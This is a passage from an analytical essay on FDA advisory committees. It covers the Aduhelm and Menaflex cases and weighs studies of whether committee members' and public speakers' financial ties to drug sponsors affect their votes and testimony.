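Nobody had asked the committee whether removing plaques was likely to help patients, and the internal council had not discussed it either. At the November meeting, Dunn had told members that the FDA was "not using the amyloid as a surrogate for efficacy". In its guidance, last issued in 2018, the agency had also said there was no sufficiently reliable evidence that a change in such markers would predict a benefit. The third voting question came closest, but it was only about whether the drug affects the biology of the disease. Members could believe that the drug clears plaques and still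 doubt that this helps patients.

On the day of the approval, Dunn explained the decision to the committee's chair in *Accelerated Approval of Aducanumab NDA for Alzheimer's Disease* (2021). He wrote that accelerated approval exists for serious diseases where some uncertainty about the benefit remains, and that the conflicting trials had led the FDA to reconsider this option, which it had discussed earlier in the drug's development. He also wrote that the committee had "not directly discussed" accelerated approval because the meeting had focused on clinical benefit. This is true, but he left out that he had told members the FDA was not considering plaque removal as a basis for approval.

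The FDA had no legal duty to consult the committee again. It told the congressional investigators that it had relied partly on data about two similar drugs, lecanemab and donanemab, and some of those data had appeared after the meeting. New evidence can justify a new decision, but it is also a good reason to go back to the advisers, since they had rejected the old evidence almost unanimously. A second meeting would probably have delayed the decision by some months.

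Later trials have not settled whether the FDA was right about plaques. Lecanemab slowed decline by 27 per cent in a large trial and received full approval in July 2023. But patients in ENGAGE and in the trials of another antibody, gantenerumab, lost about as much plaque as those in EMERGE and did no better than patients on placebo.

#### A label broader than the company's trials

The first approved label covered everyone with Alzheimer's, although the trials had enrolled only people in the early stages. The FDA had suggested the broad wording a year earlier. Biogen staff worried that this wording went beyond the evidence and could damage the company's credibility, but the House Oversight and Energy and Commerce Committees found no sign that the company had raised these concerns with the FDA. One internal document recorded "NO plan to push back on broad label indication".

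The FDA defended the broad label by saying that the drug should bind to amyloid at any stage, and that patients who started early should not lose their treatment as they got worse. After public criticism, Biogen asked for narrower wording, and the FDA agreed in July 2021. A reviewer with some distance from the company would normally ask it to justify a broad label. The FDA did not ask Biogen for its reservations, although it had some.

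#### Resignations and aftermath

Three committee members resigned within days of the approval. One of them, Aaron Kesselheim of Harvard Medical School, called it "probably the worst drug approval decision in recent U.S. history". According to Pink Sheet's *Advisory Committee Disagreement With US FDA On Approval Decisions*, the FDA approved only six products that a committee had rejected between 2017 and 2022, so the members had reason to be surprised.

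Several large hospital systems declined to offer Aduhelm, and Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, covered it only for patients in approved studies. Biogen had priced the drug at $56,000 a year and estimated peak sales of up to $18 billion a year, but it took in $3 million from the drug in 2021. The committee's rejection still had an effect, because doctors and insurers could read the same evidence and reach their own conclusions.

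### Menaflex and pressure from outside

ReGen Biologics influenced the FDA's review of its knee implant, Menaflex, mainly through complaints, appeals and political allies. Menaflex is a collagen scaffold that surgeons fit into a damaged meniscus, the cartilage that cushions the knee. ReGen ran a randomized trial comparing it with the standard operation, which removes the damaged part. FDA reviewers concluded that the early results of this comparison did not show Menaflex to be effective.

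ReGen then tried an easier route called 510(k), which requires a company to show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, rather than prove that the device is safe and effective in its own right. The FDA had been clearing surgical meshes for more and more parts of the body, and ReGen argued that Menaflex was another surgical mesh.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
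| February 2006 | Reviewers refuse the first 510(k) application; a senior official makes them withdraw the refusal because they had not first asked for more information |
| July 2006 | Reviewers refuse it again |
| November 2006 | On appeal, the head of device evaluation upholds the refusal but invites a new application for a revised use, against the reviewers' advice |
| August 2007 | The FDA refuses the second application, citing increased risk and uncertain benefit |
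| November 2008 | An advisory panel considers the third application |
| December 2008 | The FDA clears Menaflex for sale |
| March 2010 | A second panel finds the evidence insufficient |
| March 2011 | The FDA rescinds the clearance |
| September 2014 | An appeals court rules that it used the wrong procedure |

A Wall Street Journal article raised questions about the Menaflex clearance, and the FDA investigated itself. For its *Review of the ReGen Menaflex* (2009), officials interviewed 22 current and former employees and judged the original review against a definition of integrity they had written for the purpose. By that definition, a sound decision rests on a rigorous evaluation of the best available science, comes out of an open-minded process and is free from inappropriate interference.

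Some of the company's influence on the review was quite ordinary. ReGen accused the reviewers of unfair treatment, and this changed the procedure for its appeal in 2006. The head of device evaluation normally heard both sides together, but this time she met them separately, so the reviewers could not answer the company's arguments as it made them. ReGen also refused to hand over the full data from its trial, arguing that they were irrelevant to a 510(k) application. The reviewers gave in because the law gave them little power to insist.

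Pressure from outside the review division grew during the last year. Some of it came from members of Congress, and the 2009 findings described it as "extreme", according to AORN's *FDA to Rescind Marketing Clearance for Menaflex Collagen Scaffold*. The FDA's investigators found that the agency had failed to respond properly to the pressure, had excluded some individuals from parts of the scientific debate, and had relied too heavily on the panel's deliberations when it cleared the Menaflex device.

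A panel can correct an agency's mistakes only if it hears from the people who think the agency is making one. The Aduhelm committee had Massie's review. In the Menaflex case, the FDA kept some of those involved out of parts of the debate, then used the panel's discussion to support a decision that its reviewers had opposed twice. The November 2008 panel meeting might still have looked like extra scrutiny, since the FDA seldom convened panels for 510(k) applications, as Medical Device Daily pointed out at the time.

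The investigators did not prove that lobbying changed the outcome. The officials who cleared Menaflex had not properly recorded their reasons, so in many cases nobody could tell what effect the irregularities had. In a statement included in BioSpace's *FDA Announces Preliminary Results of Procedural Review of ReGen Biologics, Inc.'s Menaflex*, ReGen maintained that the science was solid and cited a large published trial.

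#### Undoing the decision

The FDA gave the evidence to scientists who had not taken part in the first review, and convened the March 2010 panel, which found too little evidence that the device reinforces and repairs tissue (BioCentury's *Menaflex collagen meniscus implant regulatory update* (2010)). That October the FDA announced that it should never have cleared Menaflex, because it had a different purpose from the meshes already on sale and worked differently. The FDA withdrew the clearance by letter on 30 March 2011, and ReGen filed for bankruptcy shortly afterwards, according to JD Supra.

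ReGen's successor, Ivy Sports Medicine, sued. In 2013 a district court accepted that the FDA has inherent power to correct its own mistakes within a reasonable time. The federal appeals court in Washington reversed that decision in *Ivy Sports Medicine, LLC v. Burwell* (2014). Congress had set a procedure for moving a device into a stricter class, and the FDA could not "short-circuit" it by rescinding the clearance, as FDA Law Blog's *Court of Appeals Holds that FDA Does Not Have Inherent Authority* (2014) explains. Judge Brett Kavanaugh wrote the majority opinion, and Judge Pillard dissented.

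The ruling was about the FDA's procedure and did not vindicate the original review. But it does make a compromised review harder to correct, because the agency may need a slower, formal process to reverse a clearance it should not have granted. In the meantime, other companies can use the device as a precedent, and one had already applied to do so by September 2009.

### When the convenor has a view of its own

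Both Biogen and ReGen had a product to sell. An agency or its political leadership can also want a particular answer, and then it may be unclear who is supposed to argue the other side.

In the summer of 2025 the FDA held two of the expert panels mentioned earlier, one on menopause and hormone therapy and one on the use of SSRIs, the most common type of antidepressant, during pregnancy. Diana Zuckerman, who runs the National Center for Health Research, was among the critics who found the panels one-sided. She told BioSpace that "they didn't want any real difference of opinion". The BioSpace article didn't list the speakers or include a reply from the panels' defenders, so we can't tell from it how unbalanced the panels were.

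A reasonable argument for this format is that companies have little reason to bring neglected worries about old drugs to the FDA, and a panel can discuss one without months of preparation. But when the FDA picks both the subject and the speakers, the presenters get a reply only if the FDA invites one, whereas at a committee meeting on a new drug, its reviewers answer the sponsor. Patients may also give a discussion at the FDA more weight than the same discussion at a conference.

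The July 2026 peptide meeting used a regular advisory committee. Wellness influencers have popularized several peptides, which are short chains of amino acids. Three years before the meeting, the FDA had barred compounding pharmacies, which make medicines for individual patients, from using four of them because of safety concerns. Fidler (2026) reports in *FDA panel endorses broader use of certain peptides* that narrow majorities voted to let pharmacies use the four again.

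| Peptide | Use that the committee considered |
|---|---|
| KPV | Wound healing |
| TB-500 | Wound healing |
| BPC-157 | Ulcerative colitis, a bowel disease |
| MOTS-c | Weight loss |

Nobody has rigorously tested any of the four peptides for these uses. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, who oversees the FDA, had embraced them, and Fidler described the votes as a victory for Kennedy's agenda. A supporter could argue that people already take these peptides and are safer getting them from a pharmacy, and that permission to compound a substance is not an approval. Neither point shows that the peptides work.

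The votes are weak evidence of political influence, since a committee that simply did what the secretary wanted probably wouldn't have split almost in half. Canen and Iaryczower's model, based on meetings up to 2020, had already suggested that the pharmacy compounding committee tends to back products that should fail, so the result may reflect a longstanding leniency. For the peptides, though, there was no sponsor with trial data for FDA reviewers to check, and the members had to decide with very little evidence on either side.

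### Splits between staff and leadership

In the Aduhelm case, the most important disagreement was inside the FDA. The Federation of American Scientists' *FDA Staff and Leadership Disagreements and the Role of the AdComm* draws on interviews with 30 current and former committee members between January and July 2024. The interviewees wanted the agency to be more open about such disputes. One said disagreements "should be a matter of public scrutiny", as long as this did not breach confidentiality. Another wanted an unbiased outsider to settle them. A third thought openness was necessary because the decisions are never "about evidence only".

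That last remark is partly a defence of the FDA's leaders. They may give more weight to a lack of alternatives or to patients' wishes than a statistician would, and they are entitled to. The complaint is that they seldom make clear which of their reasons concern the evidence and which do not. The federation was using the interviews to argue for reform and does not report how many of the 30 held each view, so the quotations show what some members think but not how common those views are.

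It mentions two other products, Elevidys and eteplirsen, both for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, that the FDA approved although its own scientists thought the evidence was inadequate. When patient-safety and research groups complained about Elevidys in 2023, the FDA's chief scientist, Namandje Bumpus, replied that the agency had reviewed the data comprehensively and considered the risks, the seriousness of the disease and the shortage of treatments.

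The FDA has had a procedure for scientific disputes since 2009 and updated it in 2021. Staff can start a formal dispute in writing and appeal against the result. But each FDA centre decides whether to adopt the recommended practices. The federation wants to make them compulsory and to bring in outside experts when a dispute affects public safety.

The internal review of Aduhelm found that the FDA had not dealt with its internal dispute early enough. That is a fair criticism of how the agency treated its statisticians, but the agency does not have to settle every dispute before a meeting. An unresolved disagreement between competent reviewers is one of the best reasons to consult a committee, provided that both sides present their own case.

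In a survey of more than 400 committee members by Gede's firm, 3D Communications, 94 per cent agreed that the FDA should have a process for explaining decisions that go against a committee's recommendation. Dunn explained the Aduhelm decision in a letter, but he sent it seven months after the vote, on the day the FDA approved the drug.

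## Do members with financial ties to the sponsor vote for it?

The Aduhelm committee rejected a case that the sponsor and the FDA had prepared together. A sponsor might expect a friendlier hearing from members it has paid. Drug companies hire leading specialists to run trials and give advice, and the FDA wants the same specialists on its committees, so the agency often has to decide whether someone with a financial tie may vote.

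Most studies since 2006 have found little or no difference between the votes of members with and without financial ties. The study covering the most votes found that members tied only to the sponsor were somewhat more likely than others to vote for its product, and that members of the sponsor's advisory boards were much more likely to. None of these studies shows whether the money changed anyone's vote.

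### Who may vote

Before each meeting, members list on a confidential form any investments, jobs, consulting work, grants and other interests that bear on its topic, including those of their spouses and dependent children. FDA ethics staff then look for two kinds of problem, according to GAO's *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026). (GAO is the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress.)

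Section 208 of the federal criminal code covers financial conflicts, where the committee's advice could affect the finances of a member or their close family. Section 502 of the government's ethics regulations covers appearance problems, where a reasonable person might doubt a member's impartiality even though the member has no such stake.

| | Financial conflict (section 208) | Appearance problem (section 502) |
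|---|---|---|
| Typical case | Shares in the sponsor or a competitor | A close relationship with someone who stands to gain, or some ties that ended more than a year ago |
| How the FDA can let the member serve | A waiver, if the interest is too small to matter or the committee's need for the member outweighs it | An authorization, if the government's interest in having the member outweighs the doubts |
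| What the public learns | The type and size of the interest and the reason for the waiver, at least 15 days before the meeting | Nothing, because ethics regulations generally prohibit disclosure, according to FDA officials |

A member who gets neither a waiver nor an authorization has to stay out of the meeting, which is called recusal. Members can also choose to recuse themselves. The rules don't apply to the industry representative.

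Congress capped the number of waivers in 2007 and removed the cap in 2012. The FDA's 2008 guidance set a $50,000 limit on the combined value of a member's conflicting interests. *Financial Conflict-of-Interest Disclosure and Voting Patterns at FDA Advisory Committee Meetings* (Ackerley, Eyraud and colleagues, 2009) describes that guidance step by step. The agency withdrew the guidance in 2019 and has not replaced it, though the 2012 law requires it to. The public therefore can't check whether the FDA treats similar ties alike.

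Waivers have become rare. From 2015 to 2024, the FDA granted them to between zero and almost 4 per cent of meeting participants each year. GAO examined the two committees that review opioid painkillers. Over 17 meetings between June 2018 and May 2025, the FDA sent members 496 invitations, which led to 15 recusals, one waiver and seven appearance authorizations. The waiver went to a member who owned between $25,000 and $50,000 of shares in two competing firms, less than 5 per cent of the member's investments outside property. The FDA published the waiver but kept the ties behind the seven authorizations confidential.

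### The first large comparison

*Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure* (Lurie, Almeida and colleagues, 2006), which later work built on, covers the transcripts of 221 FDA drug committee meetings from 2001 to 2004. Its lead author, Peter Lurie, was at Public Citizen, a consumer group that had threatened to sue the FDA for fuller disclosure of members' finances. At 73 per cent of the meetings, at least one voting member had declared a financial tie. Members declared ties in 28 per cent of their attendances, but the FDA recused them in only about 1 per cent.

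According to the Los Angeles Times' *Conflicts on FDA Panels Detailed*, 80 per cent of members' consulting agreements were worth $10,000 or less, and 70 per cent of their investments were worth $25,000 or less. Only about a fifth of members' ties were with the sponsor, and most of the others were with its competitors.

Lurie and colleagues were able to analyze votes from 76 meetings. For each meeting, they chose the yes-or-no question closest to a decision on approval. The person who entered the votes could not see which members had financial ties. The study detected no relationship between the share of members with ties at a meeting and the result of the vote.

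They then compared tied and untied members at the same meeting, which is a better test because both groups judged the same drug on the same evidence. But the comparison works only for meetings where members disagreed and some had ties. Thirty-four of the 76 votes were unanimous, and few of the remaining meetings included anyone with a tie to the sponsor.

| Members tied to | Meetings compared | Chance of a vote for the drug, relative to untied members (95% confidence interval) | Votes for the drug: expected | Votes for the drug: actual |
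|---|---|---|---|---|
| The sponsor | 11 | 0.74 (0.39 to 1.39) | 8.2 | 6 |
| A competitor | 18 | 1.20 (1.12 to 1.28) | 29.5 | 36 |
| Either | 23 | 1.10 (1.03 to 1.17) | 36.0 | 40 |

The expected votes come from a simulation in which each member with financial ties votes for the drug with the same probability as the members without ties at that meeting. We can learn almost nothing from the result for sponsor ties because it depends on six favourable votes. Members tied to the sponsor could have been anywhere from less than half as likely as their colleagues to support the drug to 39 per cent more likely, based on the confidence interval.

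The only clear difference was that members tied to a competitor were more likely to support the drug, apparently against their own interest. Lurie and colleagues suggest that members with ties to any company may generally favour the industry. They also think the FDA may have screened sponsor ties more strictly, leaving only the milder ones. The difference may be less certain than it appears from the figures, because the simulation treats the share of untied members who voted yes as exact. At a meeting with ten untied voters, that share could easily be 15 percentage points off by chance.

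Lurie and colleagues also recounted the votes without members who had ties. The margin became less favourable to the drug at 31 meetings and more favourable at eight, but the outcome never changed. Much of the 31 to 8 split is arithmetic, because removing members from a unanimous vote in favour shrinks the margin even though they voted like everyone else. If a committee of twelve backs a drug unanimously and three members have ties, leaving them out changes the vote from 12–0 to 9–0. Up to half of the votes in this analysis were unanimously in favour.

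Supporters of the FDA took the unchanged outcomes as proof that its policies worked. Lurie disagreed, telling the Los Angeles Times that nobody would accept this level of conflict in a jury. He also pointed out that members with financial ties may influence those without them, an effect that would not show up in a comparison of the two groups.

Some evidence suggests that members influence one another. *Does Seating Location Impact Voting Behavior* analyzed transcripts from the heart device panel between 1997 and 2005 and found that members whose seats made them speak later were more likely to end up in the minority. The early speakers may have shaped the majority, so a member with financial ties who spoke first could have swayed other votes. Members have voted simultaneously since 2007, but they still discuss the product beforehand.

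### Devices, vaccines and the FDA's own reading

The FDA did not dispute Lurie's calculations, but it objected to counting every vote for a drug as a vote for the industry. A member who owns shares in a competitor votes against their own interest by supporting the sponsor's drug. By this reading, tied members in the 2006 results voted against their own interests.

The FDA then paid the consultancy Eastern Research Group to repeat the study on a larger sample. Ackerley and colleagues did the work, adding later drug meetings as well as meetings on medical devices and biological products, such as vaccines. Their sample ran from 2001 to early 2008 and included 310 meetings on specific products, and they could use 172 of these in the vote analysis. They found no evidence that members with a financial interest were more likely to vote in favour of that interest.

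In one analysis, committees with a larger share of members tied to the sponsor voted slightly more favourably, though chance would produce such a pattern about 11 per cent of the time. The pattern came from the many unanimous meetings at which nobody had declared a tie, and it disappeared among divided votes.

The finding is weak evidence about device panels. Members declared ties at 62 per cent of device meetings, compared with 81 per cent of drug meetings and 91 per cent of meetings on biological products. But Ackerley and colleagues left 69 of the 101 device meetings out of the vote analysis because those panels had voted on whether a device was "approvable with conditions", and they thought the conditions might obscure any effect of a tie. That left at most 32 device meetings among the 172 analysed, too few for the combined result to show whether ties matter on device panels.

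The FDA's reading is right for members who own shares in a rival company, since they may lose money when a competing drug wins approval. It fits consultants less well, and consulting accounted for 42 per cent of the ties in the sample, compared with 26 per cent for investments. A consultant to one company doesn't lose a fee when another company's drug is approved, and may hope to work for both. It would therefore be reasonable to worry about a general sympathy for the industry, even if that isn't legally a conflict of interest.

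### Members tied only to the sponsor

*Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (Pham-Kanter, 2014) had enough data to separate members who worked only for the sponsor from those who also worked for its competitors. It covers 15,739 votes by 1,379 members on 1,168 questions, from 379 drug meetings between 1997 and 2011. It reports odds ratios relative to members without financial ties.

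| Members' tie | Odds ratio for a vote in the sponsor's favour | P value | Approximate 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsor only | 1.49 | 0.03 | 1.04 to 2.1 |
| Sponsor and competitors | 1.16 | 0.48 | 0.8 to 1.8 |
| Advisory board of the sponsor only | 4.97 | 0.005 | 1.6 to 15 |

(The confidence intervals are worked out from her odds ratios and P values.)

Pham-Kanter concludes that members tied only to the sponsor are biased towards it, but that those who also work for its competitors are not. This difference is plausible, since someone with several clients depends less on any one of them, but the study does not establish it. The odds ratios for the two groups are close, and a gap that large would arise by chance more than a third of the time if the groups voted alike. The study does show that members tied only to the sponsor vote differently from untied members.

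The advisory board result is the most striking but also the least precise, because the data fit anything from a modest effect to an enormous one. The 15,739 votes also contain much less information than the same number of independent votes would, because each member cast about eleven of them. A member who thinks a drug works and is safe will usually vote yes on several questions about it on the same day.

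### What the odds ratios mean for a vote

An odds ratio of 1.49 does not mean that a member is 49 per cent more likely to vote yes. Odds are the chance of a yes divided by the chance of a no. If an untied member has a 60 per cent chance of voting for the drug, which is close to the average in several of these studies, the odds are 60 to 40, or 1.5. For a member tied only to the sponsor:

1.5 × 1.49 = 2.24, and 2.24 / (1 + 2.24) = 69 per cent

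If a member without ties to the sponsor has a 60 per cent chance of voting for the drug, which is odds of 1.5, then a member of the sponsor's advisory board has odds of 1.5 × 4.97 = 7.46, or an 88 per cent chance. The size of this difference depends on how likely untied members are to vote for the drug.

| Chance that an untied member votes yes | Tied to sponsor only | Tied to sponsor and competitors | On the sponsor's advisory board only |
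|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 39% | 33% | 68% |
| 60% | 69% | 64% | 88% |
| 90% | 93% | 91% | 98% |

Ties make the least difference when nearly all members favour the drug anyway. Pham-Kanter herself gave similar figures at a conference, according to AJMC's *ISPOR Panelists Ask Can the FDA Advisory Committee Process Be Strengthened*. She said a tie to the sponsor raises the chance of a favourable vote by about 10 percentage points overall, and from 50 to 85 per cent for members who sit on the sponsor's advisory board or own a stake in it.

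Suppose a committee has twelve voters, and ten of them have no ties and a 60 per cent chance of voting yes. If the other two also had no ties, the committee would cast 7.2 yes votes on average. The average would rise to 7.4 if those two were tied only to the sponsor. It would rise to 7.8 if they sat on the sponsor's advisory board, so even with the strongest tie in the data, the two members together would add little more than half a vote.

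The effect on the outcome is larger than that, because some votes are close. A majority takes seven of the twelve votes, so the two members can decide the result if the other ten split 6–4 in favour or 5–5. In the first case one more yes is enough, and in the second both must vote yes. If members voted independently, one of these splits would happen about 45 per cent of the time.

| The other two members | Average yes votes out of 12 | Chance of a majority for the drug |
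|---|---|---|
| No ties | 7.2 | 67% |
| Tied to the sponsor only | 7.4 | 70% |
| On the sponsor's advisory board only | 7.8 | 79% |

Two members with ordinary financial ties to the sponsor would change the result of about one meeting in 25, and two who serve on the sponsor's advisory board would change about one in eight. These figures are probably too high for a typical meeting. Members hear the same evidence and tend to agree, so real committees split evenly less often than independent voters would. Two members with sponsor ties would also be unusual, since the Eastern Research Group's sample had less than one sponsor tie per meeting and waivers have become rarer since. The FDA may also correct some of the results changed by sponsor ties, because it is more likely to depart from a close vote than from a lopsided one.

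### The 2005 painkiller votes

In the best-known case, a 2005 FDA committee considered the risks of three COX-2 inhibitors, a class of painkillers that includes Merck's Vioxx, which had come off the market the year before. Several voters had received consulting fees from one or more of the drugs' makers. These members cast 93 per cent of their votes in favour of the drugs, compared with 56 per cent for members without ties. Lurie and colleagues recount that without the tied members, the committee would have recommended removing two of the three drugs from the market.

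These percentages give an odds ratio of about 10, twice Pham-Kanter's figure for advisory boards. If baseline support is 56 per cent, her odds ratio for sponsor-only ties would predict 65 per cent support, and her odds ratio for advisory boards would predict 86 per cent. Actual support in the painkiller votes was higher than both predictions.

The New York Times counted ten voters with industry ties. If each of them voted on all three drugs, they cast 30 votes, of which about 28 were favourable. If they had voted yes at the same rate as members without ties, about 17 would have been favourable. The difference is nearly four extra yes votes per drug. Because each would otherwise have been a no, the margin shifts by about seven, enough to reverse a close result on a large committee.

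The tied members' votes seem to reflect a favourable view of the whole class of drugs more than loyalty to one client, though the fees may have helped to form that view. They supported all three drugs almost without exception, probably including drugs whose makers had not paid them. The untied members were more selective. Most of them must have opposed two of the drugs, since removing the tied members would have reversed those two results. Their support across all three drugs was still 56 per cent, so at least two-thirds of them must have backed the third.

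People remember the painkiller meeting because its result was so striking, but one meeting can't show how often tied members change the outcome. None of the 76 votes in Lurie's sample would have had a different outcome without them. But the sample would have excluded the painkiller meeting even if it had covered 2005, because the FDA classified it as a general meeting rather than one about specific products. The public also learned less about members' ties at general meetings, where disclosure rules were looser at the time. In Lurie's data, the transcripts gave no details for 60 per cent of the ties declared at general meetings, compared with 14 per cent at product meetings.

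### Later studies that found no link

Several other studies found no association, but most were too small to rule out the one that Pham-Kanter found. Khan, Elsolh and colleagues (2021), in *Characteristics and conflicts of interest at Food and Drug Administration*, examined 34 meetings of the gastrointestinal drugs committee between 1998 and 2018. Members with sponsor ties had slightly higher odds of voting for approval (odds ratio 1.18), but the confidence interval (0.56 to 2.39) included Pham-Kanter's estimate of 1.49. Only 33 of the 476 votes came from members with sponsor ties.

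Khan and colleagues compared votes across meetings without adjusting for the quality of each drug, so they could have missed a bias if tied members happened to sit at meetings on weaker drugs. Tied members cast about a third of votes up to 2005 and 6 to 10 per cent afterwards, and none of the later ties was with a sponsor. The study is better evidence that the FDA reduced ties on this committee than that ties are harmless.

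Lurie later worked at the FDA, where he helped study the appearance problems that the agency does not disclose. *Association of Appearance of Conflicts of Interest With Voting Behavior* (Xu, Emenanjo and colleagues, 2017) covered 385 meetings between 2008 and 2014, for which the FDA had granted 201 appearance authorizations. It found no association between the authorizations and how members voted. In testimony for the Center for Science in the Public Interest, a consumer group, Lurie called this "reassuring" but acknowledged that the study was "not highly powered" (CSPI, 2024). Even if all 201 authorizations had resulted in a vote, the study could have reliably detected only a difference of about 10 percentage points or more, roughly the size of Pham-Kanter's overall effect.

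A larger study is harder to reconcile with hers. The Searle Civil Justice Institute's *FDA Advisory Committees* (2013) covers 5,719 votes at 316 drug meetings between 1997 and 2012, almost the same period. Expert members with ties voted for approval 64.2 per cent of the time, and those without ties 62.6 per cent. Members tied to the sponsor supported approval at the same rate as those tied to competitors, about 65 per cent. Excluding everyone with a tie would have changed five results, some towards approval and some away from it, while excluding only those tied to the sponsor would have changed none.

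The two studies may have reached different results partly because they grouped members differently. From 2002 to 2012, about 89 per cent of the ties in the Searle Civil Justice Institute data involved a competitor and 25 per cent the sponsor. The figures add up to more than 100 per cent because some members had both, so more than half of those tied to the sponsor must also have been tied to a competitor. Pham-Kanter found no clear effect among members with both ties, and combining them with the sponsor-only members would dilute any bias. A sceptic could reply that a researcher who divides members into enough groups will eventually find one that votes differently. The advisory board result is strong enough to withstand some of that suspicion, but the sponsor-only result, with a P value of 0.03, is not.

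The institute has interests of its own. It is part of George Mason University's law school and helped fund the study, and its board of overseers included senior lawyers from Pfizer and GlaxoSmithKline as well as judges and academics. Two anonymous referees reviewed the study, and its data came from public FDA records, which other researchers can check.

Gentilini, Raymakers and Rand's *Conflicts of Interest in United States Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees* reviews 18 studies and describes the evidence on members' votes as mixed. It finds a much more consistent link between financial ties and favourable statements among public speakers.

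### Bias, knowledge or selection

If members who serve on a sponsor's advisory board are more likely to support its drugs, the payments may have influenced them, consciously or not. But companies choose their advisers and are unlikely to choose someone who thinks the drug is worthless, so these members may have voted yes even without being paid. Advisers may also know the drug better than their colleagues and have good reasons to support it.

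These explanations lead to different predictions. If payments sway members towards the company that pays them, those tied to a competitor should be less favourable to the sponsor's drug. They weren't in Lurie's data or the Searle data. If tied members know more, their votes should separate good drugs from bad ones more accurately, not just be more favourable. The painkiller votes are evidence against this, though they are only one case. If companies pick sympathetic experts, ties should go with favourable votes even when payments are tiny, and the association should be strongest for advisory boards, whose members the company picks for their views. Pham-Kanter's results fit this explanation, but they also fit bias, because advisory boards probably also involve the closest relationships.

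In *Experts and Financial Ties*, Kyle and Camara tried to separate skill from bias with a statistical model of how members vote. They collected members' degrees, publications and research grants, along with ties that members had disclosed in their papers or that appeared in government data. Tied members published more and won more federal grants. In the model, they were both more skilled and more likely to vote for a drug, and removing the ties changed the votes only slightly. These results support the view that bias and knowledge come together, but they depend on how the model infers which drugs deserved a yes vote, which nobody can observe directly.

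Comparing tied members with untied ones can't show whether ties change votes, because the two groups differ in other ways too. Comparing the same person's votes before and after a company first hired them would tell researchers more, but it would still miss people the FDA had already recused. The vote studies all cover ties that the agency thought tolerable, so a weak association between those ties and votes doesn't show that the FDA could safely relax its screening.

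The data on ties are also incomplete. Members report their own interests, and the early studies relied on what officials read aloud at the meeting. Lurie and colleagues asked for the original forms under the Freedom of Information Act, and the FDA refused. If members with undeclared ties are counted as untied, the tied and untied groups will look more alike than they are. None of these studies can account for payments that members receive after the meeting.

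### What excluding tied experts costs

Excluding experts with industry ties would remove one source of suspicion, but it could also deprive committees of knowledge. Companies look for the best researchers, so the experts with ties are often the ones a committee needs. John Calfee, an economist at the business-oriented American Enterprise Institute who sometimes consulted for industry, told the Los Angeles Times that it is "always hard to find unconflicted, top-rate scholars". In a survey cited by the Searle Civil Justice Institute, about 60 per cent of academic medical researchers said industry involvement had contributed to their most important work.

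Excluding members with conflicts of interest can leave a committee without the expertise it needs. No cardiologist attended the meeting on whether the diabetes drug muraglitazar harmed the heart, partly because the committee's only cardiologist had a conflict. After Congress limited conflict-of-interest waivers in 2007, the head of the FDA's drug centre complained that it had become hard to fill vacancies with people who knew the relevant science. A coalition of 80 patient groups lobbied for looser rules.

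In *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts*, Cooper and Golec (2019) found little evidence from drug committees that members vote in their financial interests, and stronger evidence that expertise and links to advocacy groups affect votes. They also found that after Congress in effect excluded members with financial ties, to protect committees from the industry, members' average expertise dropped sharply and they became more likely to vote for approval.

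The fall in expertise is plausible, but the rise in approval votes could have other causes. Committees switched to simultaneous voting in July 2007, and the new limits on waivers took effect that October, so it is hard to separate the effects of the two changes by comparing votes before and after. The FDA may also have sent different kinds of drugs to committees after 2007, and the drugs may have improved.

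Lurie and colleagues argue that the FDA could find enough experts without financial ties if it made more effort. Between 2001 and 2004, members of the reproductive health drugs committee declared ties in 10 per cent of their attendances, compared with 51 per cent on the anaesthetics committee. Seven of the 16 committees were at or below 20 per cent. But some fields have more companies and fewer specialists than others, so some committees may find it harder to avoid ties. The cancer committee received 24 waivers between June 2018 and September 2024, the most of any drug committee, while nine others received none.

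A blanket ban on members with financial ties looks hard to justify on this evidence, because most ties have little or no measurable effect on votes. The case for excluding members who sit on the sponsor's own advisory board is much stronger, because the estimated effect is large, the rule would exclude few people, and the FDA could still choose from the other experts in the field.

The FDA can also use an expert's knowledge without giving the expert a vote. A limited waiver lets a member join the discussion but not the voting. The agency can instead invite the person as a guest speaker, who must disclose relevant interests but needs no formal waiver. An expert with ties might still persuade the voting members, but they would know about the ties and could question the expert. The FDA does not publish how it decides which guest speakers with ties may take part. GAO recommended in March 2026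 that it publish this process, and the health department agreed.

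## Who else at the meeting has a financial stake?

Committee members have to report their financial ties before a meeting, but many other speakers don't. Members of the public don't have to say who paid for their trip, and sponsors have been able to bring outside experts without disclosing what they pay them. Patient and consumer representatives fill in the same form as other members, but it does not clearly require them to report who funds the organisations they help to run. Researchers have found that many of these people have financial ties to industry, and public speakers with such ties are more likely to support approval. No study has shown that any of these ties changed a committee's vote.

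### Speakers at the open public hearing

The FDA's guidance (2013) reserves at least an hour of each meeting for a public hearing, which can end sooner if the speakers finish early. Companies may speak too, except the sponsor whose product is under review.

Leah Rand and colleagues studied 161 drug committee meetings from 2015 to 2023, at which 1,217 people testified 1,481 times. According to *Those with Positive Experiences or Conflicts of Interest Dominate FDA Drug Advisory Meetings*, a summary from Mass General Brigham, the hospital group where Rand works, patients and their families gave 48 per cent of the testimonies, clinicians 21 per cent and patient advocates 10 per cent. Another 13 per cent came from public health advocates, whose organisations do not represent a particular disease. Forty-three per cent of speakers reported a tie, usually money that a drug company had given to them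 or their organisation.

Overall, 82 per cent supported approval. Public health advocates, such as Public Citizen, were the exception and opposed it in 72 per cent of their testimonies. Speakers who declared a tie were 11 per cent more likely to support the drug than those who declared none. If that is a relative difference, support was roughly 87 per cent among speakers with a tie and 78 per cent among those without.

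Support was even stronger among patients who had taken the drug, often in a trial, and their families, 99 per cent of whom wanted the FDA to approve it. Money can hardly have made much difference to a figure that high. A more likely explanation is that people who did badly on the drug didn't come.

Earlier studies covered other periods and committees and counted ties in different ways.

| Meetings | Testimonies | With a known tie | For approval |
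|---|---|---|---|
| All drug committees, 2001–2004 | 771 | 37% | Not measured |
| Cancer drugs, 2009–2014 | 103 (patients and patient groups only) | About 30% | Over 90% |
| Anaesthetics and painkillers, 2009–2017 | 112 | 25% | 68% |
| All drug committees, 2015–2023 | 1,481 | 43% | 82% |

In the oldest figures, from a 2006 study by Lurie and colleagues, 89 per cent of the ties that public speakers declared were with the sponsor, compared with about a fifth of committee members' ties. Since 41 per cent of speakers made no statement about their finances, the true share with ties was probably above the reported 37 per cent.

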